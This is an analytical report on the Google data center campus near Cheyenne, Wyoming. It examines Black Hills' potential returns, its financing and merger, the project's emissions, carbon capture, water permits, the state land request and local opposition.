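Black Hills can profit from the Google campus in two ways. It can charge a fee on the power it buys from Tallgrass and AEP and resells. It can also earn a return on the shareholders' money it invests in the $1.8 billion of gas-fired generation it will own. The return will probably bring in much more than the fee, but the company has to raise a great deal of money first.

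### A fee or a return

Black Hills could earn a fee with little investment. At an illustrative $1 per MWh, with the campus at 80 percent of full load, the company would earn about $10 million a year after federal income tax, and Wyoming has no corporate income tax.

A utility pays for its own plant partly with loans and partly with shareholders' money, known as equity. The allowed return has to cover the interest on the loans as well as the shareholders' profit. If equity makes up half of the $1.8 billion and earns 9.75 percent, close to what American regulators commonly allow, the shareholders' return in the first year is

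$900 million × 9.75% ≈ $88 million.

This is only part of what Google would pay. If the loans cost 5.5 percent and Google repays the plant over 20 years, the first year's charge looks like this:

| Part of the charge | Million dollars |
|---|---|
| Repayment of the plant's cost | 90 |
| Interest on $900 million of loans | 50 |
| Return on $900 million of equity | 88 |
| Federal income tax on that return | 23 |
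| Total, before fuel and running costs | 251 |

Only the $88 million is profit, and it shrinks as Google repays the plant. A longer repayment period therefore makes the plant more profitable:

| | Repaid over 20 years | Repaid over 35 years |
|---|---|---|
| Return in the first year | $88 million | $88 million |
| Return in the tenth year | $48 million | $65 million |
| Total return over 20 years | $921 million | $1,279 million |
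| Cost still unpaid after 20 years | $0 | $771 million |

With the longer period, shareholders would earn about $360 million more by 2048 if the plant opened in 2029, but would risk losing the balance still unpaid when the contract ended.

The few published figures suggest $88 million is a reasonable estimate, though perhaps a little high. Debt made up 53 percent of Black Hills' capital at the end of June 2026. If the company financed the plant in the same proportions, equity would be 47 percent of the cost and the first year's return would be $82 million. Google's contract may also set a return other than 9.75 percent, and each percentage point of difference would change the first year's return by $9 million.

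Utilities often earn less than regulators allow, because their costs rise between rate cases. NorthWestern, Black Hills' merger partner, had a return on equity of 8.03 percent (Sanders, 2026, *NorthWestern (NASDAQ:NWE) Issues Earnings Results*). At that rate, $900 million would earn $72 million. A plant whose one customer pays its actual costs should come closer to its target return than a whole utility does.

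### What the plant would add to earnings

Black Hills had annual revenue of $2.3 billion and a profit margin of 13 percent shortly after the Google announcement, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Black Hills (BKH) Stock Price, News & Analysis*. That is a profit of about $300 million, so another $88 million would increase it by 29 percent.

Existing shareholders would gain less than that, because the company has to find the $900 million of equity. Its dividend yield of 3.64 percent and market value of $5.8 billion imply it pays out about $210 million of its profit each year. The remaining $90 million or so also has to support the rest of its construction program. So most of the equity for Google's plant will probably come from new shares, whose owners will be entitled to part of the profit.

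If Black Hills sold $900 million of shares at $76.50, roughly the price around 9 October, it would issue 11.8 million. Ignoring the merger for now, the result would be:

| | Without the plant | With the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Annual profit | $301 million | $389 million |
| Number of shares | 75.8 million | 87.6 million |
| Earnings per share | $3.97 | $4.44 |

Earnings per share would rise by 12 percent. Black Hills could achieve the same increase without building anything or issuing securities if it charged Google a fee of about $3.60 per MWh. But Google would have little reason to pay a middleman that much, whereas a utility that owns a plant can cite its actual costs when it asks for a return.

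Earnings per share could also fall before they rise. If the company sold all the shares while the plant was under construction, the same $301 million in earnings would be divided among 87.6 million shares, or $3.44 each. Utilities can usually record a financing allowance as income while they build, which reduces the effect on reported profit, but the cash arrives only when customers start paying. Black Hills can limit the problem by selling shares gradually and using Google's advances for as long as the contract allows it to keep them.

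### Growth targets and the old investment plan

Before it signed with Google, Black Hills treated large new data centers mainly as a possible source of extra earnings. On its 2025 results call, transcribed by AlphaStreet, management spoke of its "upside Data center pipeline" and forecast 6 percent earnings growth for 2026, with earnings of $4.25 to $4.45 per share, excluding merger costs. The company kept that range in May and again in August, when analysts expected $4.33 on average, according to *Black Hills (NYSE:BKH) Updates FY 2026 Earnings Guidance* (Hupp, 2026).

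The long-term target was for earnings per share to grow 4 to 6 percent a year, and management expected to reach the upper half of that range. At 5 percent a year, the 12 percent increase in the example would take a little over two years. The Google plant therefore adds substantially to the company's growth, but a single plant cannot raise the growth rate permanently. Its return starts to fall after the first year, and Black Hills would need further projects to keep growing at the same pace.

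The company's five-year investment plan came to $4.7 billion in May. According to MarketBeat's *Black Hills Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), management's plan included 600 MW of data center load by 2030, out of a pipeline of more than 3 GW. Google's campus alone should draw 1.8 GW by then, so the plan can have included only a small part of it, if any. Adding the whole $1.8 billion would raise planned spending to

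$4.7 billion + $1.8 billion = $6.5 billion,

an increase of 38 percent, provided that all the work falls within the same five years.

Black Hills had investment-grade credit ratings and about $500 million of cash and unused credit in May, enough to begin construction but far too little to finish it. If it borrowed more, a credit-rating agency might downgrade it well before its debt reached the lenders' limit of 65 percent of capital. A downgrade would make borrowing more expensive for the group's other projects, which is a good reason to issue shares even though they dilute earnings.

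### How investors reacted

Black Hills was among the top gainers on the New York Stock Exchange on 7 October, the day after the announcement (Investorideas Newswire, 2026, *Energy Stock Black Hills Corp. (NYSE: BKH) Soars on Google Data Center Deal*). Two days later, the shares traded at about $76.50, near the top of their 52-week range of $58 to $78. They reached a new 52-week high of $79.16 on 22 October (Edgeman, 2026, *Black Hills (NYSE:BKH) Sets New 52-Week High*).

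The plant's return alone would not justify a large rise in the share price. Shareholders' $900 million investment in the plant would make the company more valuable only if it earned more than they required. If they required 8 percent and earned 9.75 percent, the surplus would be about $16 million in the first year and would then decline. Discounted to the start, 20 years of surplus would be worth roughly $100 million, or less than 2 percent of the company's $5.8 billion market value.

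Investors may have been paying for other benefits too. The signing ended the risk that Google would leave Black Hills with turbine orders and $377 million to repay, and it gave the company the prospect of some fee income on the contracted plants. It also made the rest of the data center pipeline more believable, a view that Microsoft's further agreements in November partly supported.

The merger agreement of August 2025 valued NorthWestern's shares at $3.6 billion, which implies a price of about $60 for a Black Hills share at the time. Black Hills shares had gained roughly a third by late October 2026, but they were already rising before the public knew that Google was the customer, so part of the gain had nothing to do with the announcement.

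### The merger with NorthWestern

Black Hills Corp. renamed itself Bright Horizon Energy when its merger with NorthWestern closed in November 2026, and NorthWestern became its subsidiary. The new name should not affect the Google agreements, because Cheyenne Light still has the same parent company.

In the all-stock merger, NorthWestern's owners received shares instead of cash, at a rate of 0.98 of a Bright Horizon share for each share they held, and Bright Horizon issued about 60.2 million new shares, according to secwatch.observer. With the roughly 75.8 million existing shares, the total is about 136 million. Black Hills' former shareholders own about 56 percent of the combined company, and NorthWestern's own about 44 percent.

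The approvals took most of 2026. Black Hills' shareholders had approved the merger by early May, as Black Hills Corp. (2026) announced with its first-quarter results. Nebraska was the first state to agree, on 19 May, and attached protections for customers, according to the Nebraska Public Service Commission's *PSC Approves Natural Gas Merger, Sets Customer Protections* (2026). South Dakota followed in June. The Montana commission approved the merger by three votes to two, according to MATR's *Montana's Public Service Commission approved a $15.4 billion merger* (2026). The $15.4 billion in that title is the value of both companies together, including their debts, so it is much larger than the $3.6 billion for NorthWestern's shares.

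The companies had fixed the 0.98 exchange ratio in 2025, more than a year before Google signed. Black Hills' shareholders therefore could not ask for better terms after the data center deal, and they now share its profits with NorthWestern's shareholders. If NorthWestern earns as much per new share as Black Hills earned per existing share, the combined company would earn about $540 million a year. The Google plant would then raise earnings per share by about 7 percent, compared with 12 percent for Black Hills alone.

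The merger also spreads the risk. Under the same assumption, the return from Google's plant would be 14 percent of total profit in the plant's first year, instead of 23 percent without the merger. A larger company can usually borrow more easily, although this merger brought in no new cash for construction. Under its new charter, the company can issue up to 300 million shares, up from 100 million, so it has ample room to sell more.

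NorthWestern earned $0.58 per share in the third quarter of 2026, below the $0.73 analysts had expected, Sanders reported. The profit the combined company can reinvest may be lower than the simple estimate, though one poor quarter does not change the case for the merger. Management also has to combine two utility groups while Cheyenne Light builds the largest project in its history.

### What could go wrong for shareholders

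Black Hills reserved much of its generating equipment before the signing, which probably fixed the price of some of the machines. It still has to pay for labor, foundations and connections in a county where Google and Tallgrass are hiring thousands of construction workers. If the plant cost 20 percent more than planned, the overrun would be $360 million. Under a contract that passes on all reasonable costs, Google would repay that sum and Black Hills would earn a return on it. Under a fixed-price contract, shareholders would lose more than Black Hills earned in the year before the merger.

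A delay would cost less but could last a long time. If the plant were fully paid for but not yet running, each year of delay would postpone $88 million of profit, and Black Hills would still owe its lenders about $50 million in interest. Google might also be entitled to compensation if its buildings had to wait for power.

Some causes of delay are outside Black Hills' control. In early December 2026, Wyoming postponed a decision on leasing 1,700 acres of state land to Google and Tallgrass. The companies say they need exclusive access, potentially for 70 years (Bleizeffer, 2026, *Wyoming delays decision on Google, Tallgrass data center lease*). If the delay slowed the campus, Black Hills could have a finished plant before Google needed its full output. A minimum payment in the contract would protect Black Hills from losing revenue.

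Google is a safer customer than Crusoe or another young developer would have been, so a weak exit clause is a bigger risk to shareholders than Google's bankruptcy. If Google left at the end of 2038 without paying off the plant, the $900 million outstanding under the 20-year schedule would exceed a year and a half of profit, even for the merged company. Black Hills could recover some of it by selling power or moving equipment, but probably not all.

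Reselling power also carries risk. If Google left and Cheyenne Light still had to pay Tallgrass, one year of payments at the assumed $250 million would equal about 20 years of income from a $1 fee. Credit-rating agencies may also treat such long purchase commitments partly as debt, which would leave the company less room to borrow for its own plant.

Other large customers will make the group less dependent on Google but not on data centers. Microsoft and Meta also run data centers, so a fall in demand for AI computing could affect all three companies at once. Data centers probably also account for much of the recent growth in Cheyenne Light's small system, whose record peak rose from 393 MW in the first quarter to 439 MW in July.

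The Public Service Commission could also attach conditions to the plant's certificate or take longer to decide than the schedule allows. A project that Google pays for should be easier to approve than one that raises household bills, but the commission would have more reason to object if the contract left other customers exposed to its costs.

Politics could also limit the growth that investors expect after this project. Voters went against the industry on 40 of 41 data center ballot measures in November 2026, according to Reuters' *Google plans $17 billion Wyoming data center amid rising threats of curbs* (2026). *2026 Q3 earnings roundup* (Lutz, 2026) reported that utility executives across the country responded by talking less about their data center pipelines and more about affordable power and other sources of growth. The signed agreements give the Google project some protection from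 a change in public opinion, but the other projects in Cheyenne Light's pipeline are more exposed because many still need contracts and permits.

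## Emissions, water, land and local opposition

The air permit that Wyoming issued to Tallgrass on 2 July 2026 covers 42 turbines and up to 900 MW of AEP's fuel cells. According to measuredai, the potential emissions are 10.4 million tons of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. Carbon dioxide equivalent counts methane and other greenhouse gases as the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming.

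### Potential and likely emissions

"Potential to emit" is a legal measure of the most a plant could emit if it ran at full capacity for all 8,760 hours of the year, subject to any enforceable limits in its permit. Regulators use it, rather than a forecast, to decide which rules apply to a plant before anyone knows how often it will run. American permits use short tons, so 10.4 million tons is about 9.4 million tonnes.

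Google's campus cannot use that much power, so actual emissions should be much lower. Burning a dekatherm of natural gas releases about 53 kg of carbon dioxide. At an average of 7 dekatherms per megawatt-hour, each megawatt-hour produces 0.37 tonnes. If the campus uses 85 percent of its full load over a year, the result is

1,800 MW × 0.85 × 8,760 h ≈ 13.4 million MWh

13.4 million MWh × 0.37 tonnes ≈ 5 million tonnes,

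or a little over half of the permitted potential. Wyoming's energy use releases roughly 55 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, so a single customer would add about 9 percent.

The estimate is most likely to be too low in the early years, when small turbines that release about 0.53 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour will supply much of the power. The estimate also leaves out methane that escapes from wells and pipelines before the gas reaches Cheyenne. Every 1 percent of the gas that leaked would add the equivalent of another half a million tonnes of carbon dioxide to the campus's emissions.

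It is unclear whether the 10.4 million tons include the fuel cells. All 42 turbines running continuously would emit about 9.2 million tons, and 900 MW of fuel cells would add about 3 million, for a total of about 12.2 million. The permit's figure is between 9.2 million and 12.2 million, so the permit may count the fuel cells but limit the hours of some turbines.

### Local air quality

Greenhouse gases do the same harm wherever they are released, but other pollutants mostly harm people nearby. Nitrogen and oxygen from the air combine in a turbine's flame to form nitrogen oxides, including nitrogen dioxide, which irritates the lungs. Turbines also release fine particles, less than 2.5 micrometers across, that people can breathe deep into their lungs. Fuel cells have no flame and produce very little of either pollutant.

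Under Wyoming's rules, as reproduced in EPA's *Chapter 06 permitting requirements* (2018), an applicant must show the state that a new plant will not significantly worsen existing air quality. Where the air already meets national standards, large plants also need a federal Prevention of Significant Deterioration review, which requires the best available pollution controls and a computer model of how the pollution will spread. Tallgrass's project was large enough to require this review for all nine regulated pollutants.

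The project narrowly met the air pollution limits in the model. Fine particles reached 96 percent of the annual limit. One-hour nitrogen dioxide, including other sources, reached 99.7 percent of the federal limit of 100 parts per billion. The remaining margin of 0.3 parts per billion is far smaller than the likely error of any such model.

These results are for the worst location under demanding assumptions, and the air at most homes should be well within the limits on most days. But the thin margin will make it hard to add turbines. To expand the campus toward the 10 GW in the original announcement, a developer would have to find cleaner equipment, place it farther away or cut emissions from the first plants.

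The permit requires Tallgrass to set up air monitors within 180 days after the turbines start running and to keep the monitors running for at least three years. Residents will be able to compare the measurements with the model.

It is unclear whether the state has decided on Tallgrass's July request to change the fleet to 56 turbines. The lower total capacity should reduce pollution overall, but the regulator has good reason to ask for new modeling because changing the turbines and their locations could still increase pollution in some places.

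### Black Hills' own plant

Tallgrass's permit does not cover the gas-fired generation that Black Hills plans to build for $1.8 billion, but Black Hills has applied for a separate permit that may cover it. The Wyoming Department of Environmental Quality's *Courtesy Public Notice of Request for a Permit* (2026) describes an expansion of the Cheyenne Prairie Generating Station, an existing gas plant, from 140 MW to 692 MW. Black Hills would add three simple-cycle turbines and 24 large piston engines that run on gas.

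The 552 MW expansion is close to the 590 MW of grid service that Google is to receive. It would cost $1.8 billion, or about $3,260 per kilowatt, almost the same as the average for Tallgrass's turbines. However, the notice dates from July, three months before the Google agreements, and does not mention Google. The applicant is Black Hills Electric Generation, not Cheyenne Light, and Black Hills has other data centers to supply. The expansion is the best candidate so far, but the match is unconfirmed.

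If this is the right plant, a break in the lateral that Tallgrass started for the campus should not stop it, because Cheyenne Prairie had its gas supply long before then. Black Hills expected construction to take 37 months and the plant to be operating by the fourth quarter of 2029, so the company would have to buy power for the grid service until then.

The state's Industrial Siting Council, which weighs the social, economic and environmental effects of large projects, scheduled a hearing on the expansion for 9 November. The outcome is unclear. Black Hills also sought faster approval for the three turbines, which would bring the station to 260 MW, by asking to amend the existing permit. According to the Wyoming Department of Environmental Quality's *Courtesy Notice to Review Black Hills Corporation’s Request to Amend the Permit* (2026), the department intended to approve the turbines on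 or after 10 August unless a party to that permit asked for a hearing.

### Capturing the carbon dioxide

Google plans to address the emissions mainly through carbon capture and storage, which separates carbon dioxide from a plant's exhaust and injects it deep underground. The plan starts with the fuel cells because their carbon dioxide is easier to separate.

A turbine mixes its fuel with a lot of air, so carbon dioxide makes up only about 4 percent of the exhaust, and most of the rest is nitrogen. A capture plant has to pass all this gas through a chemical that absorbs carbon dioxide, then heat the chemical to release the carbon dioxide. The equipment is large, and the heating and pumping use part of the power plant's output.

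Carbon dioxide and steam form on the fuel side of a fuel cell, where a ceramic layer keeps nitrogen out, according to an air filing with the New Mexico Environment Department. Cooling the exhaust turns the steam into water and leaves a stream rich in carbon dioxide, with some unused fuel to remove. The design must keep that stream separate from air, because burning the leftover fuel in ordinary air would mix nitrogen back in.

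Tallgrass could send the carbon dioxide to a hub it already operates in the same part of Wyoming, which was built mainly for emissions piped in from ethanol plants. When Crusoe and Tallgrass announced the campus in July 2025, they said the hub would "provide long-term carbon capture solutions" for the turbines (Smith, 2026, *Wyoming County Approves What Could Become Largest Data Center*).

The hub handles carbon dioxide only after it has been captured. A reader's comment on measuredai's article describes it as a compression station that takes carbon dioxide from other companies and sends it to injection sites with their own permits. A reader's comment is weak evidence, but the description fits how such hubs normally work. The campus would still need capture equipment, a pipe to the hub and enough room in the storage wells.

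The companies have gone furthest toward carbon capture with the fuel cells. Reuters described AEP's planned plant as "equipped with carbon capture and storage technology," while Williams referred more cautiously to "carbon capture targets." Capture on the turbines is only under engineering study and may not be built. *Google pledges millions in local taxes and STEM grants for Wyoming project* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Google hopes to capture carbon from 1 GW of generation. That is about 300 MW more than the fuel cells can produce, so it probably includes some turbine capacity.

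Emissions depend heavily on the turbines, as a rough calculation shows. If the fuel cells ran continuously, they would produce 6.15 million MWh and about 2.2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The next table assumes 90 percent carbon capture and ignores the energy that capture uses.

| Capture | Carbon dioxide released (million tonnes a year) |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| Fuel cells only | 3 |
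| Fuel cells and all other plants | 0.5 |

If only the fuel cells had carbon capture, the campus would still release about three-fifths of the carbon dioxide it produces, though it would be cleaner than an ordinary gas-powered data center.

It is unclear when carbon capture would start, and the date matters almost as much as the capture rate. AEP must have the fuel cells ready by the end of 2028 to qualify for its tax credit, and no publicly known term requires AEP to wait for the capture equipment before running them. Each year of running without it would release about 2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide that Google could otherwise have stored.

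Capturing carbon could also earn the owners a federal tax credit of $85 for each tonne stored underground, or about $170 million a year for 2 million tonnes. The tax rules determine whether they could claim all of it on top of the investment credit for the fuel cells.

### Google's climate goals

Google has aimed to halve its emissions from 2019 levels by 2030 and to run on carbon-free electricity at every hour on every grid where it operates. According to S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026), the company remains publicly committed to ambitious goals and contracted for a record 12 GW of clean energy in 2025. But Google acknowledged in its June 2026 environmental report that AI had slowed its progress toward its goals.

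If that 12 GW averages 30 percent of its capacity, it will produce about 31 million MWh a year, more than twice what the Cheyenne campus would use. Google could therefore match the campus's annual use with clean energy from elsewhere. The hourly goal is stricter, because wind power in another state does not make the electricity in Cheyenne carbon-free on a still night. None of the known plants for the campus runs on renewable energy. Smith reported that later stages might include solar power, but Google has not announced any such stage.

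Google argues that gas power with carbon capture belongs among its clean sources because it can run at any hour. Google's *Our first carbon capture and storage project* describes Broadwing, a gas plant of more than 400 MW in Decatur, Illinois, that should capture about 90 percent of its carbon dioxide and store it more than a mile underground. Google agreed to buy most of the plant's power. ESG Today's *Google Adds Gas + Carbon Capture to Data Center Clean Energy Portfolio* called this the first corporate agreement of its kind.

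Operators have nearly a decade of experience injecting carbon dioxide from ethanol production at Broadwing's site in Illinois, but the power plant there is expected to start by early 2030. The fuel cells in Cheyenne are due more than a year earlier, so Google cannot wait for results from the Illinois plant before it settles the Wyoming design.

Google has also shown that it will accept gas power without carbon capture, though the evidence so far suggests it wants capture where practical. The research firm Cleanview found that gas had no visible role in Google's data center strategy before 2025. Since then, besides Broadwing and a possible Nebraska project, both with capture, Google has chosen a Texas campus where Crusoe is building a 933 MW gas plant without it.

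Suppliers are more confident about carbon capture. In Axios' *AI surge gives carbon capture a new push* (2026), Bloom Energy's chief executive, KR Sridhar, said that big technology companies "will be the leaders in demonstrating carbon capture." He has an obvious interest, since Bloom makes the fuel cells. Cheyenne was not among the five projects Axios named in April, which suggests that the Wyoming plan is recent.

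### Water

Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. Many data centers remove this heat by evaporating water, which is cheap and efficient but uses up the water. Telecompaper reported that Google will cool the Cheyenne campus with air instead. In these systems, liquid in a closed loop carries heat from the machines to radiators, and fans blow outside air across the radiators. The fans use extra electricity, though less in a cool climate like Cheyenne's.

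In its plan for the site, Google commits to "no ongoing water demand for cooling operations" after the first fill. At the county hearing in January 2026, when the project was still Crusoe's, the applicant said each data center would need about as much water for that fill as 20 households use in a year, and less than three households' worth after that.

The groundwater permits allow far more. Measuredai counted seven filings with the State Engineer's Office that together permit between 620 million and 645 million gallons a year. Nearly all of that is allotted to two wells. One is for construction, and its permit to pump expires at the end of 2030. The other, a permanent industrial well, is limited to 315 million gallons, and its permit is the only one that lists cooling as a use.

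If a household uses 110,000 gallons a year, the promise and the permit compare as follows:

| | Gallons a year | Households |
|---|---|---|
| Ongoing use promised for four data centers | Less than 1.3 million | Less than 12 |
| Ceiling for the permanent well | 315 million | About 2,900 |
| Ceiling for all the permits | 620 to 645 million | 5,600 to 5,900 |

The permanent well could therefore legally supply about 240 times what the data centers are supposed to need, but that is still too little for the campus to rely on evaporative cooling. Evaporating a gallon of water removes about 2.5 kilowatt-hours of heat, so 315 million gallons would remove only about 6 percent of the heat that the campus produces in a year. This makes Google's commitment to air cooling believable.

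The spare allowance may be for other purposes, such as the steam equipment at the power plants, or it may reflect a cautious request made before the design was final. Whatever the reason, it weakens the promise as a legal protection, because the permit would already allow Google or a later owner to use more water.

The campus will take no city water, so it will not compete directly with Cheyenne's households for their supply. Its permanent well may draw from either of two deep rock formations, the Lance or the Fox Hills, but not both. A well open to both could let water move between them. Neighbors who rely on wells in the same formation have more reason to worry than city residents.

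At an open house in September, Google also promised to replenish the local watershed, McCollum reported. Doing this by restoring a stream or wetland may help near the surface, but rain and streams usually take a very long time to refill deep formations.

The project's claims about water use will be easier to check than many of its other claims. The first annual reports for the production wells, due on 15 February 2027, will mostly show water used for construction, so the cooling promise cannot be properly checked until the first buildings are open.

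### The request for state land

The county has already approved 1,375 acres of private land for the campus and the power hub. Google and Tallgrass have also asked Wyoming for exclusive use of about 1,700 acres (2.7 square miles) of state land in Laramie County, an area larger than the industrial park. Bleizeffer (2026) reported in *Wyoming state land would be closed to public* that this would mean a "public closure", potentially for 70 years.

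State officials considered the request on 3 December and delayed a decision, according to Bleizeffer. It is unclear whether the companies want the land mainly for construction, security or later expansion. Closing it only during construction would be a much smaller loss to the public than closing it until the 2090s, almost half a century after the power agreements end.

In August, Cowboy State Daily's *Developers Now Targeting Public Lands To Build Huge AI Data Centers* (2026) reported that nobody had yet proposed a data center on Wyoming's 30 million acres of public land. The new request would extend the project's effects well beyond the private ranch that the county rezoned, though it may not put computers on state land.

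The Board of Land Commissioners, which consists of the governor, secretary of state, treasurer, auditor and superintendent of public instruction, makes the decision. Much of the state's land is held in trust to earn money for schools, so the board must consider income as well as public access. In WyoFile's *Migration concerns stall Path of the Pronghorn bottleneck development*, about a different lease, a state lands official said that the board's fiduciary duty leads it to lease land but that it has "broad discretion to lease or not lease." It can therefore refuse Google and Tallgrass, or ask for more money, a shorter term or a smaller closure.

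### Residents and supporters

Opposition began before Google's name was public. According to Cowboy State Daily's *Huge Cheyenne Data Center Grows To 2.7 Gigawatts* (2026), neighbors criticized the project at the January hearing and urged the county commissioners to reconsider. The developers had just presented plans for 2.7 GW of generation, which the newspaper reported was almost three times Wyoming's present power use. The commissioners approved the plans unanimously.

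Residents also had to judge the project without knowing who would use it. The county had a confidentiality agreement with Crusoe, though not with Google, and did not tell residents until July that Google had taken over.

Some opponents distrust the promises. Madrid (2026), in *Sorry, governor. Opposing data centers doesn’t make us sheep*, wrote that industry has a habit of promising Wyoming residents "the moon" and that the data center boom is no different. The worry is reasonable because Wyoming has had repeated booms and busts in coal, oil and gas. It applies best to promises without enforceable terms, such as the water commitment and the capture plan for the turbines.

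Supporters point to jobs and tax revenue. Walter wrote that Google promised thousands of jobs in its announcement, and Udinmwen reported pledges of millions of dollars in local taxes and grants for science and technical education. Mitsubishi Power, which is supplying the large turbines, said the power hub would create more than 100 long-term local jobs.

Most of the thousands of jobs will probably be temporary. Construction would employ up to 2,500 workers at the data center and up to 2,740 at the power hub, but a finished data center needs few people for its size. The hub would have 100 permanent jobs, or one for every $70 million invested. These are likely to be good jobs, but they would not be enough to justify the project.

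Tax revenue is the better argument. Wyoming taxes commercial property on 9.5 percent of its value. At an assumed local rate of 7 percent of that amount, each $1 billion of taxable property would bring in about $6.7 million a year. If exemptions and falling equipment values left only $3 billion of the campus taxable, the total would still be about $20 million a year, much of it for schools. Households would benefit whether or not they worked at the campus, but the people living closest would bear most of the noise, traffic and pollution.

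### The November elections

Google announced its $17 billion investment on 5 November 2026, two days after the midterm elections. Voters had sided against the industry on 40 of the 41 data center measures on ballots across the country, according to a count by the election reference site Ballotpedia, cited by Reuters. Candidates opposed to new data centers also won important races in Texas and Georgia. Bloom Energy's shares fell more than 14 percent on fears of new restrictions.

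The count of 40 out of 41 probably overstates average hostility, because data center measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organized, but it is too lopsided to reflect only a few local disputes. Party politics doesn't protect the industry in Wyoming either. Donald Trump won more than 70 percent of the state's vote in 2024, but concern about land, water and outside companies is common among conservative voters too.

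The Cheyenne project had most of its approvals before the vote. Opponents can still influence the remaining decisions, and the state land request is the most exposed to politics because elected officials will decide it. All five seats on the land board were up for election in November, and Governor Mark Gordon, who has supported data centers, leaves office in January 2027. If the board does not decide before then, the request will go to his successor and the other newly elected commissioners.
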